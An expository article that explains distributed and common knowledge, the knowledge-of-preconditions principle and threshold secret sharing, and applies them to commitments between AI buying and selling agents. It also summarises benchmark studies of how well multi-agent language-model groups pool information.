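# Distributed knowledge, common knowledge and commitments among AI agents

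## Commitments and the kinds of group knowledge

Distributed knowledge and common knowledge are two senses in which a group can know something. A group has distributed knowledge of a fact if someone who combined everything the members know would know it, even if no single member does. A fact is common knowledge in a group if every member knows it, every member knows that every member knows it, and so on without end. Both belong to epistemic logic, which deals with statements about who knows what. The philosopher David Lewis coined the term "common knowledge" in 1969, in a book on social conventions. Game theorists took up the idea in the 1970s, and in the 1980s computer scientists began to use both notions to work out what networked computers can and cannot do together. The same questions arise for AI agents, which are language-model programs that negotiate, buy and act for their users.

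In a sale between two such agents, one acts for the buyer and the other for the seller. Either the buyer's agent must release the payment and the seller's agent the goods, or both must withdraw. If the buyer's agent pays and the seller's agent withdraws, the buyer loses money and gets nothing. The buyer's agent can see its user's account and the seller's agent can see the warehouse, but each learns about the other side only through messages, which may arrive late or not at all. So before it acts, each agent has to know something about both the account and the warehouse, and usually something about what the other agent knows.

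Agents already make deals of this sort. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold personal belongings for the company's employees, making 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees then exchanged the goods in person. Agents that also pay and ship would have to settle the exchange by message. Walmart also uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate low-value purchasing contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026).

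### Four kinds of commitment

A commitment is a constraint that an agent accepts on its future actions and that other agents can rely on, so even the simplest commitment involves what others think. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), an actor commits itself when going back on a course of action would be impossible or costly for it, and the commitment is credible when others believe that the actor will follow through.

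Commitments differ in how closely they tie one agent's acts to another's. A one-sided promise ties them least, as when the seller's agent promises to hold its price until Friday, whatever the buyer's agent does. (In a notation common in research on multi-agent systems, the seller's agent is the debtor and the buyer's agent the creditor.) In an ordered sequence, each act may happen only after the one before it, as when the seller's agent ships only once the buyer's agent has paid. An all-or-nothing agreement, like the sale above, requires that all the agents complete or all withdraw, though they may do so at different times. The seller's agent may finish an hour after the buyer's agent, and in that hour it can receive messages and learn things. Simultaneous action allows no such delay, because if one agent acts, all of them must act at that same moment, as when several servers must switch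 to a new encryption key together.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) sorts commitments differently, by whether one agent can make them alone or several must consent, and by whether they are conditional. Conditions matter in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. An unconditional promise to cooperate leaves the other player free to exploit it, but a promise to cooperate if the other player does can remove the temptation to defect. The agent making a conditional promise must then find out whether the condition holds, which is where a theory of knowledge becomes useful.

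### Runs, local states and what an agent knows

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) set out the model of knowledge on which most later work in this area builds. Its basic object is the run, one complete possible history of the agents and their surroundings. A point (r, t) is the moment at time t in run r. Agent i's local state at that point, r_i(t), is all the information the agent has then. For a language-model agent, this would include its instructions, the conversation so far and whatever it has read from tools or stored memory. A system is the set of all runs that could occur, given the agents' programs and the behaviour of the network.

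Two points are indistinguishable to an agent if its local state is the same at both:

(r, t) ∼_i (r′, t′) if and only if r_i(t) = r′_i(t′).

An agent knows a fact φ if φ holds everywhere the agent might be, for all it can tell:

K_i φ holds at (r, t) if and only if φ holds at every point (r′, t′) with (r, t) ∼_i (r′, t′).

Since every point is indistinguishable from itself, an agent can know only what is true. An agent also knows what it knows and what it does not know.

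An agent's knowledge depends on which runs are possible as well as on what it has seen. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses, 2016) gives the example of Alice, who sends Bob a message at time 1 that reaches him at time 2. If the network sometimes drops messages, Alice does not know at time 2 that Bob has the message, because a run in which the network dropped it would look the same to her. If every message arrives after exactly one time step, she does know, even though she has received no reply and her local state is the same as in the first case.

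Knowledge in this sense does not require a mind. Moses points out that a lamp's switch in the ON position knows that the lamp is shining, provided the bulb can never burn out and the wiring always works. An agent also knows everything that follows from its local state, whether or not it could ever work it out. This idealisation is harmless in showing that agents cannot do something, because if an agent that drew every possible conclusion would still lack the knowledge, a real agent lacks it too. It is less safe in showing that agents can do something, since a language model may have the decisive line somewhere in a long conversation and fail to use it.

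### From one agent to a group

Halpern and Moses define several states of knowledge for a group G of agents. These states are easier to compare on a graph where each point is a dot and a link for agent i joins any two dots that agent i cannot tell apart. Each link represents uncertainty, so an agent with fewer links knows more.

| Notation | In words | φ must hold at |
|---|---|---|
| D_G φ (distributed knowledge) | someone with the information of all members combined would know φ | every point that has a link to the actual one for all members at once |
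| S_G φ (someone knows) | at least one member knows φ | every point that has a link to the actual one for that member |
| E_G φ (everyone-knows) | each member knows φ | every point one step away along any member's links |
| E_G^k φ (k-level knowledge) | everyone knows that everyone knows ... φ, with "everyone knows" k times | every point that k steps can reach, along any members' links |
| C_G φ (common knowledge) | E_G^k φ holds for every k | every point that any number of steps can reach |

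Distributed knowledge uses the intersection of the sets of points that the members consider possible, so the group can rule out a point if any member can. Everyone-knows uses the union, so φ must hold at every point that any member considers possible. For k-level knowledge, φ must hold at every point reachable in k steps, where each step follows one member's link from a point to another that the member considers possible there, and the member may change between steps. In symbols, E_G^1 φ is E_G φ, and E_G^(k+1) φ is E_G applied to E_G^k φ. The definitions have hardly changed since. *Optimality of Simultaneous Consensus with Limited Information Exchange* (2025) uses the same ones, with G as the set of agents that have not crashed.

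Common knowledge looks unattainable at first, since it consists of infinitely many statements. But it has an equivalent definition with no infinite list. C_G φ holds exactly when everyone in G knows both φ and C_G φ:

C_G φ ↔ E_G(φ ∧ C_G φ),

and C_G φ is the weakest condition for which this equivalence is true. From this comes a practical test. Suppose that whenever some event is present, φ is true and every member of the group knows that the event is present. Then φ is common knowledge whenever the event is present. Everyone knows of the event, so everyone knows that everyone knows of it, and the same step repeats as often as one likes. A single event, if it is public enough, supplies all the levels at once.

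### An example with four worlds

Let x stand for "the buyer has the money" and y for "the seller has the goods". Agent 1, the buyer's agent, sees whether x is true. Agent 2, the seller's agent, sees whether y is true. They have not yet exchanged any messages, and all four combinations are possible. With 1 for true and 0 for false, and x written first, the graph is a square:

```
(1,1) ---agent 1--- (1,0)
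  |                   |
agent 2            agent 2
  |                   |
(0,1) ---agent 1--- (0,0)
```

Both x and y are true, so the actual world is (1,1), at the top left. Agent 1 cannot tell it from (1,0), and agent 2 cannot tell it from (0,1).

At (1,1), neither agent knows "x and y", the fact that the sale can go through. Agent 1 considers (1,0) possible and agent 2 considers (0,1) possible, and "x and y" is false in both worlds. The only world that both agents consider possible is (1,1) itself, where "x and y" is true, so D(x and y) holds.

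The weaker fact "x or y" means that at least one side is ready. Agent 1 knows it because it is true at both (1,1) and (1,0), and agent 2 knows it because it is true at both (1,1) and (0,1). Hence E(x or y) holds. But agent 1 considers (1,0) possible, and at (1,0) agent 2 would see that the goods are missing and consider (0,0) possible, where "x or y" is false. Agent 1 therefore does not know that agent 2 knows "x or y", so E^2(x or y) fails. This failure corresponds to the two-step path from (1,1) to (0,0) on the graph.

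Suppose next that the operator of the marketplace, whom both agents trust completely, announces "x or y" to the two of them together. Each agent already knew this, but now each also sees the other hear it, so the announcement removes (0,0) from the graph for both. Three worlds remain, (1,0), (1,1) and (0,1), and "x or y" is true at all of them. Every path from the actual world now stays within those three, so "x or y" is common knowledge. If the operator had instead sent each agent the same sentence privately, with neither aware of the other's message, (0,0) would still be two steps away and "x or y" would not be common knowledge. Even after the public announcement, neither agent knows that the sale can go through. That remains distributed knowledge until one of them reports what it sees.

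### The hierarchy and where it collapses

Each state of group knowledge implies the weaker ones below it:

Cφ → ... → E^(k+1) φ → E^k φ → ... → Eφ → Sφ → Dφ → φ.

*Comparing Knowledge* (2025) accordingly treats common knowledge as the strongest attitude of this kind that a group can have. The arrows cannot in general be reversed, and the square of four worlds, before the announcement, gives counterexamples for several of them. There, "x and y" is distributed knowledge, but no single agent knows it. Agent 1 knows x, but not everyone does. Everyone knows "x or y", but not everyone knows that everyone knows it.

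Halpern and Moses hold that all the levels are distinct for processors that each have their own memory and communicate over a network. They also hold that the differences matter in practice, because for any two neighbouring levels there is some action for which the higher level suffices but the lower one does not.

The hierarchy collapses when the agents' knowledge all comes from one shared memory. Every agent then has the same local state and therefore the same links, so the intersection of their links is the same as any one agent's links. Two points joined by a chain of links have the same memory contents, so a direct link already joins them. Whatever one agent knows is therefore common knowledge, and D, S, E, E^k and C all coincide.

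Designers of AI systems often give a team of agents a common scratchpad or task board. This seldom matches this case fully, because each agent usually has private instructions or a private conversation as well. If every agent sees the current board at every moment, whatever follows from its contents is still common knowledge, but the private facts are not. If the agents check the board only now and then, an agent that has just read a new entry cannot tell whether the others have read it, so the entry need not be common knowledge even though every agent has access to it.

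### Why acting on a condition requires knowing it

The terms of a commitment usually mention only facts and acts, not knowledge, as in "Ship only if the buyer has paid." Moses connects such terms to knowledge through what he calls the knowledge-of-preconditions principle. A fact ψ is a precondition, or necessary condition, of an action if ψ is true at every point in every run at which the agent performs that action. By the principle, if ψ is a necessary condition for agent i's action, then so is K_i ψ (agent i knows ψ).

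The proof assumes that the agent's local state alone determines whether it performs the action. Moses calls such an action "conscious", again without implying a mind. Suppose, contrary to the principle, that the agent performs the action at some point (r, t) where it does not know ψ. By the definition of knowledge, ψ is false at some point (r′, t′) that the agent cannot distinguish from (r, t). The agent has the same local state at both points, so it also performs the action at (r′, t′). Since ψ is false there, ψ is not a necessary condition for the action, which contradicts the premise.

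He illustrates this with a cash machine whose bank allows it to pay only customers in credit. Alice is in credit, but when she comes, the machine cannot reach the rest of the bank, so it refuses her. The bank wrote no rule about what the machine must know, but if the machine paid Alice in this state, it would also pay a customer without credit who came while it was disconnected, and so break the bank's rule.

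A language model that picks its words partly at random does not quite fit the assumption, since it may pay on one occasion and refuse on another in the same local state. This randomness does little to remove the need to know the precondition, because an agent that sometimes pays in a given local state can also pay at an indistinguishable point where the precondition is false, unless the precondition itself depends on the random choice. Moses mentions variants of the theorem for protocols in which the local state does not fully determine the agent's actions.

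Given this principle, we can work out from a commitment's terms what knowledge it requires. If the seller's agent may promise delivery only when the goods are in stock, it must know that they are in stock when it promises. Now suppose the terms set a sequence, in which the buyer's agent may pay only after the buyer has approved the purchase, and the seller's agent may ship only after the buyer's agent has paid. The buyer's agent must then know of the approval when it pays. The seller's agent must know of the payment when it ships, and since the buyer's agent could not have paid without knowing of the approval, the seller's agent must also know that the buyer's agent knows of it. (This assumes that an approval, once given, stays given, and that agents remember what they have done.) The result is a one-way chain of nested knowledge.

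In an all-or-nothing agreement, the buyer's agent may complete only if the seller's agent has completed or is sure to do so later. The buyer's agent may therefore have to know what the seller's agent will do, which it can know only if something already binds the seller's agent. When two agents must act simultaneously, each act is a precondition of the other. Each application of the principle then adds a layer of knowledge that is itself a precondition, so the principle applies again, without end. Moses proves that any precondition of a simultaneous action must be common knowledge when the agents act, which is why two armies whose messengers may not get through can never guarantee a joint attack.

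Distributed knowledge, by contrast, does not satisfy any agent's precondition on its own. In the square of four worlds, if the agents may complete the sale only when x and y are both true, neither may act. This holds even when the sale is sound and together they have all the information needed to know that it is.

Knowledge is necessary for the action, but having it does not make an agent act, or act well. Moses concludes that a designer must get the required information to the agent and also make sure the agent detects that it has it. *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Nasiri, Arvenaghi and colleagues, 2026) moves the detection from the language model to a separate component, the guard. The model may only propose an action, and the guard permits it if its precondition holds in an exact symbolic record of who knows what. In their example, three agents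 each start with one secret, and a model proposes a call between agents a and b on the condition that a does not yet know b's secret. The guard permits the call, after which a and b know both secrets, so it refuses the same call if the model proposes it again. The paper presents an architecture and proofs but no experiments, so whether real conversations can be turned into such a record is still an open question. Producing that record looks like the harder part for purchases agreed in free text.

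### Knowledge and belief

Unlike a belief, knowledge must be true. This difference matters when agents rely on each other's word. Suppose the seller's agent writes that the goods are in stock. The buyer's agent knows this only if the goods are in stock in every possible run in which it would be in the same local state. If the seller's agent sometimes lies or makes mistakes, the message alone gives the buyer's agent at most a belief.

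The problem is worse when agents may be Byzantine, that is, may depart from their protocol in any way, including by sending false messages. *Communication Modalities* (Kuznets 2024) reports work in which even an agent's own record of events may be false. For any local state, there is then a possible run in which the agent is like a brain in a vat and nothing it remembers happened. So no agent can know that any particular event happened, even in a run where every agent works perfectly. Together with the knowledge-of-preconditions principle, this would seem to imply that an agent can never react to anything.

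The remedy, which Kuznets traces to earlier work by Moses, is to let the agent act on a belief of a specific kind:

B_i φ = K_i(correct_i → φ).

In words, agent i knows that if it is working correctly, then φ is true. A correct agent's beliefs of this kind are always true, so it can act on them safely. A faulty agent's beliefs may be false, but other agents could not rely on it to follow the protocol anyway. *Optimal Simultaneous Byzantine Agreement, Common Knowledge and Limited Information Exchange* (2025) defines group versions of these beliefs, replacing everyone-knows with everyone-believes and common knowledge with common belief. To trust others, an agent needs a further assumption, such as that at most f agents are faulty. If f + 1 different agents then send it the same message, at least one of them is correct, so the message is true.

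Nasiri and colleagues let an agent assign a positive weight to every history it considers possible, and count a fact as known only if its probability is exactly one. Changing the weights does not change what the agent knows, as long as they all stay positive, because a single history in which the fact is false brings the probability below one. An agent that is 99 percent sure that the payment has cleared does not know it, so the guard would block the shipment.

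That strictness is right when the condition must hold every time. Many real agreements require only that it almost always hold, and the knowledge-of-preconditions principle does not apply to these as it stands. *Probably Approximately Knowing* (Zamir and Moses, 2020) describes a protocol in which Alice sends Bob two messages, each with a one-in-ten chance of being lost, and then acts regardless of his reply. Bob acts if he receives at least one message, so when Alice acts, he acts with her 99 percent of the time. Occasionally, Alice learns from Bob's reply that he received neither message, and she still acts, knowing that she is acting alone.

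## Distributed knowledge and what pooling makes possible

In the square of four worlds, distributed knowledge that the sale can go through does not let either agent complete it, and neither agent can tell that they jointly have this knowledge. At (1,1), the buyer's agent considers (1,0) possible, where the goods are missing and the combined information would show that the sale cannot go ahead. The buyer's agent therefore cannot act on a clause such as "pay as soon as our combined information shows that both sides are ready" until someone reports that the goods are ready.

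Both agents do know that pooling would settle the matter, because their combined information determines x and y at each of the four worlds. That knowledge is enough to support a promise to pool. The seller's agent promises to report whether the goods are in stock, and the buyer's agent promises to report whether the money is there. Each can keep its promise without knowing anything about the other side, because it reports only what it sees.

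The agents can also delegate the decision to an aggregator, which receives everyone's information and acts on the result. Van der Hoek, van Linder and Meyer, in *Group Knowledge Isn't Always Distributed*, call such a recipient a "wise man". Once truthful reports from all the members arrive, the aggregator knows what was only distributed knowledge among them. An escrow service that holds both the payment and the goods can then release them, even if neither trading agent yet knows that the sale is sound. But the agents must have handed over control beforehand. If they still have to pay and ship themselves, the aggregator's knowledge does not help them until it reports back.

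Pooling can also reveal facts about the group as a whole. Halpern and Moses call this "fact discovery" and give deadlock as an example. Suppose the seller's agent will not ship until the buyer's agent pays, the buyer's agent will not pay until a lender's agent releases a loan, and the lender's agent will not release the loan until the goods ship. Each agent knows only whom it is waiting for, so the deadlock is distributed knowledge. To detect it, the seller's agent can send an inquiry to the buyer's agent, and each agent that receives the inquiry forwards it to the agent it is waiting for. If the inquiry comes back, the seller's agent knows that the agents are waiting in a circle. It can then break the deadlock by shipping before it is paid, even if no other agent learns of the deadlock.

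### Before and after talking

A common explanation of distributed knowledge is that it is what the members would know after talking to each other. Ågotnes and Wáng (2016), in *Resolving Distributed Knowledge*, show that this is wrong with a sentence of the form "p is true and agent 1 does not know it". In the sale, such a sentence is "the goods are in stock and the buyer's agent does not know it":

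y ∧ ¬K_1 y.

This sentence is true at (1,1), the only world that both agents consider possible there, so the group has distributed knowledge of it. But if the seller's agent reports the stock, the buyer's agent learns y and the sentence becomes false. The buyer's agent could never know the sentence, since it would have to know y and also not know y. *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge* (Galimullin and Kuijer, 2025) describes distributed knowledge as backward-looking, because it concerns what was true before the members combined their information.

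The difference matters for commitments that depend on what agents do not know. Suppose an auction may close only if no bidder knows another's bid. Bidders who showed each other their bids to check this condition would break it. A silent aggregator could check it without breaking it, which fits Ågotnes and Wáng's suggestion to read distributed knowledge as the knowledge of a third party outside the group.

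### A fact that no exchange of statements can deliver

Most commitments concern facts such as stock and payment, which stay the same when somebody learns them. Even then, talking may not be enough for a group to learn everything it has distributed knowledge of. Van der Hoek and colleagues give the example of three computer scientists working on a theorem. One has proved a first lemma, another has proved a second, and the third has proved that the two lemmas together imply the theorem. If they meet, they can combine these results and derive the theorem. The principle of full communication generalises this example by requiring that whatever a group has distributed knowledge of must follow logically from statements that individual members know. Van der Hoek and colleagues prove that the standard definition of distributed knowledge violates this principle.

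Their counterexample has six worlds, but Roelofsen (2005), in *Exploring Logical Perspectives on Distributed Information and its Dynamics*, gives one with four. Its links form the same square as in the sale. The language, however, has only one basic fact, p, which is true at two opposite corners:

```
(1,1) p -------agent 1------- (1,0) not p
   |                             |
agent 2                       agent 2
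   |                             |
(0,1) not p ---agent 1------- (0,0) p
```

We can read p as "the two sides match", meaning that both are ready or both are unready. The agents can assert or deny p, combine statements, and talk about who knows what, but they have no words for x or y, the facts they see.

At (1,1), p is distributed knowledge because (1,1) is the only world that both agents consider possible. But at every world, each agent considers one world with p and one without p possible, so neither agent ever knows whether p is true. "Agent 1 does not know p" is therefore true at all four worlds. More generally, whether any statement in this language is true at a world depends only on whether p is true there, so an agent can know a statement only if it is true at all four worlds. Every such statement is true at (1,0), where p is false, so p cannot follow from what the agents know, however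 long they talk.

The obstacle is the vocabulary. If the language had words for x and y, one agent could say that the money is there, the other could say that the goods are there, and p would follow. Van der Hoek and colleagues prove that full communication succeeds in any finite model where, for every two worlds, some statement is true at one and false at the other, because each agent can then describe exactly which worlds it has ruled out. Roelofsen's *Distributed knowledge* (2007) characterises all the models in which the principle holds.

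One response is to change the definition. *Contraction Semantics for Distributed Knowledge* (Roelofsen and Wang, 2005) proposes merging any worlds that no statement can distinguish before working out what the group knows. In the example, the two p worlds merge, and so do the other two. This leaves two worlds that are linked for both agents, so p is no longer distributed knowledge. Galimullin and Kuijer do not choose between the two approaches, because agents might share information without making statements, for instance by merging their databases or neural networks.

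They compare 12 definitions, which differ in the form and amount of information that agents share, whether they take turns, and whether one member or all of them must learn the fact. If each agent shares a single statement, turn-taking makes no difference, and whenever one member can learn the fact, all of them can. Since "and" can join any finite number of statements into one, these distinctions matter little for real agents, which send finitely many messages.

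Designers may still have to consider whether the agents' language can express what they observe. Agents that write free text can usually describe what they see. If a protocol allows only price, quantity and delivery date, an agent cannot report that the packaging is damaged, even if this fact would change the decision. The designer can then add a field for the packaging's condition or let the agents exchange their raw records.

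### What the group knows after sharing

To describe the situation after sharing, Ågotnes and Wáng introduce an operator, R_G. The formula R_G φ means that φ is true once the members of G have shared all their information. In the graph, sharing removes any link that the members do not all have in common. Agent i's new links are

- the intersection of the links of all members of G, if i is in G;
- i's old links, if i is outside G.

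R_G φ is true at a world if φ is true there in the new graph.

In the square, no two different worlds are linked for both agent 1 and agent 2, so sharing removes every link between different worlds. At (1,1), each agent then considers only (1,1) possible, and "x and y" is common knowledge. The sentence "the goods are in stock and the buyer's agent does not know it" was distributed knowledge before sharing but is false afterwards. The operator does not depend on what the agents can say, so it also makes p common knowledge in Roelofsen's example.

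Ågotnes and Wáng use the operator to work out when distributed knowledge can become common knowledge:

R_G C_G φ ↔ D_G R_G φ.

In words, φ is common knowledge in the group after sharing exactly when the group had distributed knowledge beforehand that φ would be true after sharing. This holds because sharing gives all members the same links, so distributed and common knowledge coincide, as they do with one shared memory. For a fact that sharing does not change, such as whether the goods are in stock, the right-hand side is D_G φ.

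This result assumes that the members share everything and that the sharing is public. Ågotnes and Wáng compare the sharing to a meeting behind closed doors, where outsiders can see who is meeting but cannot hear what they say. The assumption fails when agents send reports over a network that may drop messages, because the sender may not know whether its report arrived.

Balbiani, van Ditmarsch and Lerouvillois (2026), in *Resolving Asynchronous Distributed Knowledge*, drop the assumption that outsiders notice when agents pool their information. In their example, Anne knows p, Bill knows that p implies q, and Cath knows that they know these things. If Cath sees Anne and Bill share their information, she knows that both of them now know q. If they could have shared it without her noticing, she still considers it possible that Anne does not know q. Suppose that a courier's agent is allowed to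 book a van only when both trading agents know that the sale is on. If the trading agents pool their information through a private channel, they may both know this, but the courier's agent cannot act until one of them tells it that they do.

### A key that two of three agents must combine

Sometimes a group wants to ensure that no member can act alone, unlike the agents so far, who wanted to overcome that limitation. Suppose three agents, A, B and C, manage a joint account, and a payment requires a secret key. The group wants any two agents together to be able to pay, but no agent alone. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) shows how to divide the key to achieve this.

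In a (k, n) threshold scheme, as *How to Share a Secret* defines it, n agents each hold one piece of the secret. Any k pieces make the secret easy to compute, while k − 1 pieces leave all its possible values equally likely. For k = 2, the scheme uses a straight line. Take 3 as the secret, and work modulo 7, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 7. The program that sets up the scheme picks a slope at random from 0 to 6, in this case 2. The line is

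f(z) = 3 + 2z (mod 7).

The secret is f(0). A receives f(1) = 5, B receives f(2) = 7 = 0 (mod 7), and C receives f(3) = 9 = 2 (mod 7).

Any two agents can recover the line. From A's share to B's, z rises by 1 and the value changes from 5 to 0, so the slope is −5, which is 2 modulo 7. Going back one step from A's share gives the secret, 5 − 2 = 3. From A's share to C's, z rises by 2 and the value changes by 2 − 5 = −3, which is 4 modulo 7, so the slope is again 2 and the secret is again 3.

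A alone knows only that the secret plus the slope equals 5 modulo 7. Every secret is consistent with this, each with exactly one slope:

| Possible secret | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope that would give A the share 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

All seven slopes were equally likely, so A's share does not favour any secret over another. The same holds for B and C, because 7 is prime and multiplication by 2 or 3 modulo 7 can always be undone. The key is therefore distributed knowledge in every pair of agents, although no agent knows it. (In practice, the prime must be far larger, since anyone could try seven keys.)

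Because the key is divided, the commitment not to pay alone is credible. B and C can rely on it even if A later receives new instructions or turns out to be dishonest, because A lacks the information needed to break the commitment. Dividing the key also protects the group if one share is lost and a thief copies another, since the two remaining shares still give the key and the thief learns nothing about it from a single share.

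This commitment prevents agents from acting alone, but it does not oblige them to cooperate, and any two can block a payment by refusing. If two agents pool their shares, both learn the key, and either could then make further payments alone. A trusted device can prevent this by rebuilding the key, signing one payment and erasing the key. An agent can also sabotage a payment by submitting a false share. If B submits 1 instead of 0, the line through A's and B's points has slope 3 and gives the wrong secret, 2. With C's share, the agents could detect the error because the three points would not lie on one line, but they could not tell who lied.

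### Do language-model agents pool what they know?

The logic shows what agents could learn by pooling, but real agents may fail to share what they have or to combine what they receive. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) studies this with hidden-profile tasks, a method from social psychology. Each agent in a group receives some shared facts, which favour a wrong option, and some facts that no other agent has. Only the combined facts point to the right option. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

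In one task, four agents choose among three destinations. All of them know that West City and East Town offer places to stay and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows something the others don't. The first knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and the second knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together, these facts rule out the bridge. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a massive fire blocks the truck, which together rule out the tunnel. The right choice is North Hill, which has a driveway as well as the trails.

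Their benchmark, HiddenBench, has 65 such tasks for groups of three or four. The researchers wrote three tasks, adapted five from studies of people and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 generate the rest. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents, answering before any discussion, were right at least 80 percent of the time when given all the facts and at most 20 percent of the time when given only their own facts.

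Across 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families, groups were right 30.1 percent of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7 percent for single agents with all the information. Gemini-2.5-Pro had the best group score, 67.1 percent, but scored 98.1 percent as a single agent with all the information. On the three tasks the researchers wrote, human groups also did worse after discussion than individuals with all the information, scoring 38.5 percent compared with 60.4 percent. On the same tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 23.3 percent in groups and 73.3 percent as a single agent with all the information.

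To find out whether sharing or integration was to blame, Li and colleagues changed how groups communicated on 18 of the tasks:

| Condition | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| A further agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Exchange facts first, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent's facts disclosed in the first round | 92.6% | 98.2% |

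When the agents had all the facts, they nearly always reached the right answer, so they failed mainly at sharing information. They often agreed on an option before the decisive facts came up. The size of the improvements is less certain, because the same models did much better in ordinary discussion on the wider benchmark, where GPT-4.1 scored 32.1 percent across all the four-agent tasks and Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 55.0 percent across the full set.

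Simply telling agents to share helps less. On the three tasks the researchers wrote, GPT-4.1 groups scored 36.7 percent when told that their information might differ and 46.7 percent when told to share everything. A promise to pool is therefore more reliable if the protocol collects the facts itself instead of letting each agent decide what to mention. Exchanging facts first is a compromise. For two rounds, each agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives a reason why the leading option may be wrong. Each agent then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining doubts before voting.

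Newer work tries other ways to bring out missing facts. *BASIS* uses the HiddenBench tasks and instructs agents to consider what the others might know or lack. *Consilience* (2026) has the system control the discussion by deciding when to ask for missing evidence, challenge a conclusion or stop.

*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on problems that require exact calculation. It splits the data for 30 tasks among 2 to 100 agents, which communicate by direct messages, broadcasts or shared files. Some tasks, such as finding the largest number that any agent holds, only require collecting results. Others, such as computing running totals, depend mostly on neighbouring agents' data. The hardest, such as sorting a list spread across all the agents, may require information from every agent. Average success rates were 36.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1, 16.9 percent for GPT-OSS-120B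 and 8.2 percent for Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B.

Liu and colleagues also gave single agents all the data. On the hardest tasks, a single GPT-OSS-120B agent with two agents' worth of data succeeded 80.0 percent of the time, against 41.0 percent for a team of two. With 50 agents' worth, the single agent succeeded 26.7 percent of the time, and a team of 50 never did. The exact gap is uncertain because the paper's figures for teams of two disagree. They average about 62 percent across the three kinds of task in this comparison, but the overall results give 34.4 percent for the same model and team size. If the lower figure is right, splitting the data reduces success by more than this comparison shows.

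Liu and colleagues conclude that agents communicate well enough but fail to integrate what they receive. Their breakdown of failures supports this only in part. In 28.6 percent of the runs that they classified, agents had received all the data but calculated wrongly, in one case submitting 619 instead of 620. In 37.2 percent, however, agents submitted an answer before they had gathered enough. One agent in a team of 100 answered after contacting only 28 others. In 29.9 percent, the agents ended up with different answers. (A run could fall into more than one category.)

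The two benchmarks reveal different weaknesses partly because their tasks differ. In HiddenBench, agents don't know that they are missing information, but they can solve the task once someone shares a few sentences. In Silo-Bench, agents know that the others hold data, but they must collect many pieces and calculate with them exactly. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But general ability may not be enough, since Li and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy with full information reliably predicted how well its groups performed.

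Delegating to an aggregator has its own limits. When agents in Silo-Bench had to find the largest number, they sent nearly all their messages to one agent without being told to, and this worked well. On the hardest tasks, teams with such a leader did worse than teams without one, because the leader had more data than it could process.

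## What everyone knows, and what they know of each other

Agents may all know a fact without knowing that the others know it. For many commitments this does no harm. Suppose every seller's agent in a marketplace has promised to withdraw any product that its maker recalls. The recall is the only precondition for withdrawing the product, so an agent that knows of the recall can act correctly whatever the other agents know or do. If everyone knows of the recall, every agent can keep its promise. The marketplace operator can inform each agent with a separate message, and no agent has to find out whether the others received theirs.

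It is not enough for everyone to know a fact when the right action depends on what another agent will do. Suppose the marketplace has always quoted prices before tax, and the operator sends each agent a private notice that prices should now include it. The buyer's agent and the seller's agent both read the notice, but each thinks the other has not. Each gains 3 if both follow the new convention, 2 if both follow the old one, and 0 if they follow different ones and misunderstand the price. An agent that expects the other to follow the old convention gains 2 by doing the same and 0 by switching. Both therefore keep to the old convention, although both know the new one and would gain more if they both switched.

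One more level of knowledge may not change what the agents do. If the buyer's agent learns that the seller's agent has read the notice, but the seller's agent still thinks that the buyer's agent has not, the seller's agent will keep quoting prices before tax. The buyer's agent can work this out, so it will keep reading them that way. Halpern and Moses call turning a fact into common knowledge "fact publication", and their example is a new convention in a computer network.

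A designer can sometimes avoid the problem by stating the convention in each message. If the seller's agent writes "tax included" beside the price, the buyer's agent can read the price correctly even if it has never heard of the convention. The seller's agent can then switch without knowing anything about the buyer's agent.

### The muddy children

Some tasks need several levels of knowledge but not all of them. Halpern and Moses illustrate this with a well-known puzzle. In a group of children, k have mud on their foreheads. Each child can see every forehead except their own. Their father says, "At least one of you has mud on your head," and then repeatedly asks whether any of them can prove that they are muddy. The children are truthful, reason perfectly and answer at the same time. They all say no to the first k − 1 questions, and at question k the muddy children say yes.

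If two or more children are muddy, every child can see that at least one is muddy before the father says so. But if he never said it, no muddy child could ever answer yes.

Take two children, Alice and Bob, who are both muddy. With 1 for muddy and 0 for clean, and Alice written first, the graph is again a square:

```
(1,1) ----Bob---- (1,0)
  |                 |
Alice             Alice
  |                 |
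(0,1) ----Bob---- (0,0)
```

Each child's links join worlds that differ only in whether that child's forehead is muddy. As with "x or y" in the sale, E m holds at (1,1) but E² m fails, because two steps lead to (0,0), where m is false. Without the father's statement, repeating the question would not help. In all four worlds, each child has a link to one world where it is muddy and one where it is clean, so both children would always say no, and their answers would not rule out any world.

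The father's statement rules out (0,0). At (0,1), Bob would now know that he is muddy, and at (1,0), Alice would know that she is. When both say no to the first question, they rule out those two worlds as well. Only (1,1) is left, so both say yes to the second question.

With a third muddy child, Carol, there are eight worlds, and the actual one is (1,1,1):

| Event | Worlds it removes | Worlds left |
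|---|---|---|
| The father says that m is true | (0,0,0) | 7 |
| All say no to the first question | (1,0,0), (0,1,0), (0,0,1) | 4 |
| All say no to the second question | (1,1,0), (1,0,1), (0,1,1) | 1 |

A single muddy child would have said yes to the first question, and two muddy children would have said yes to the second, so at the third question all three know that they are muddy.

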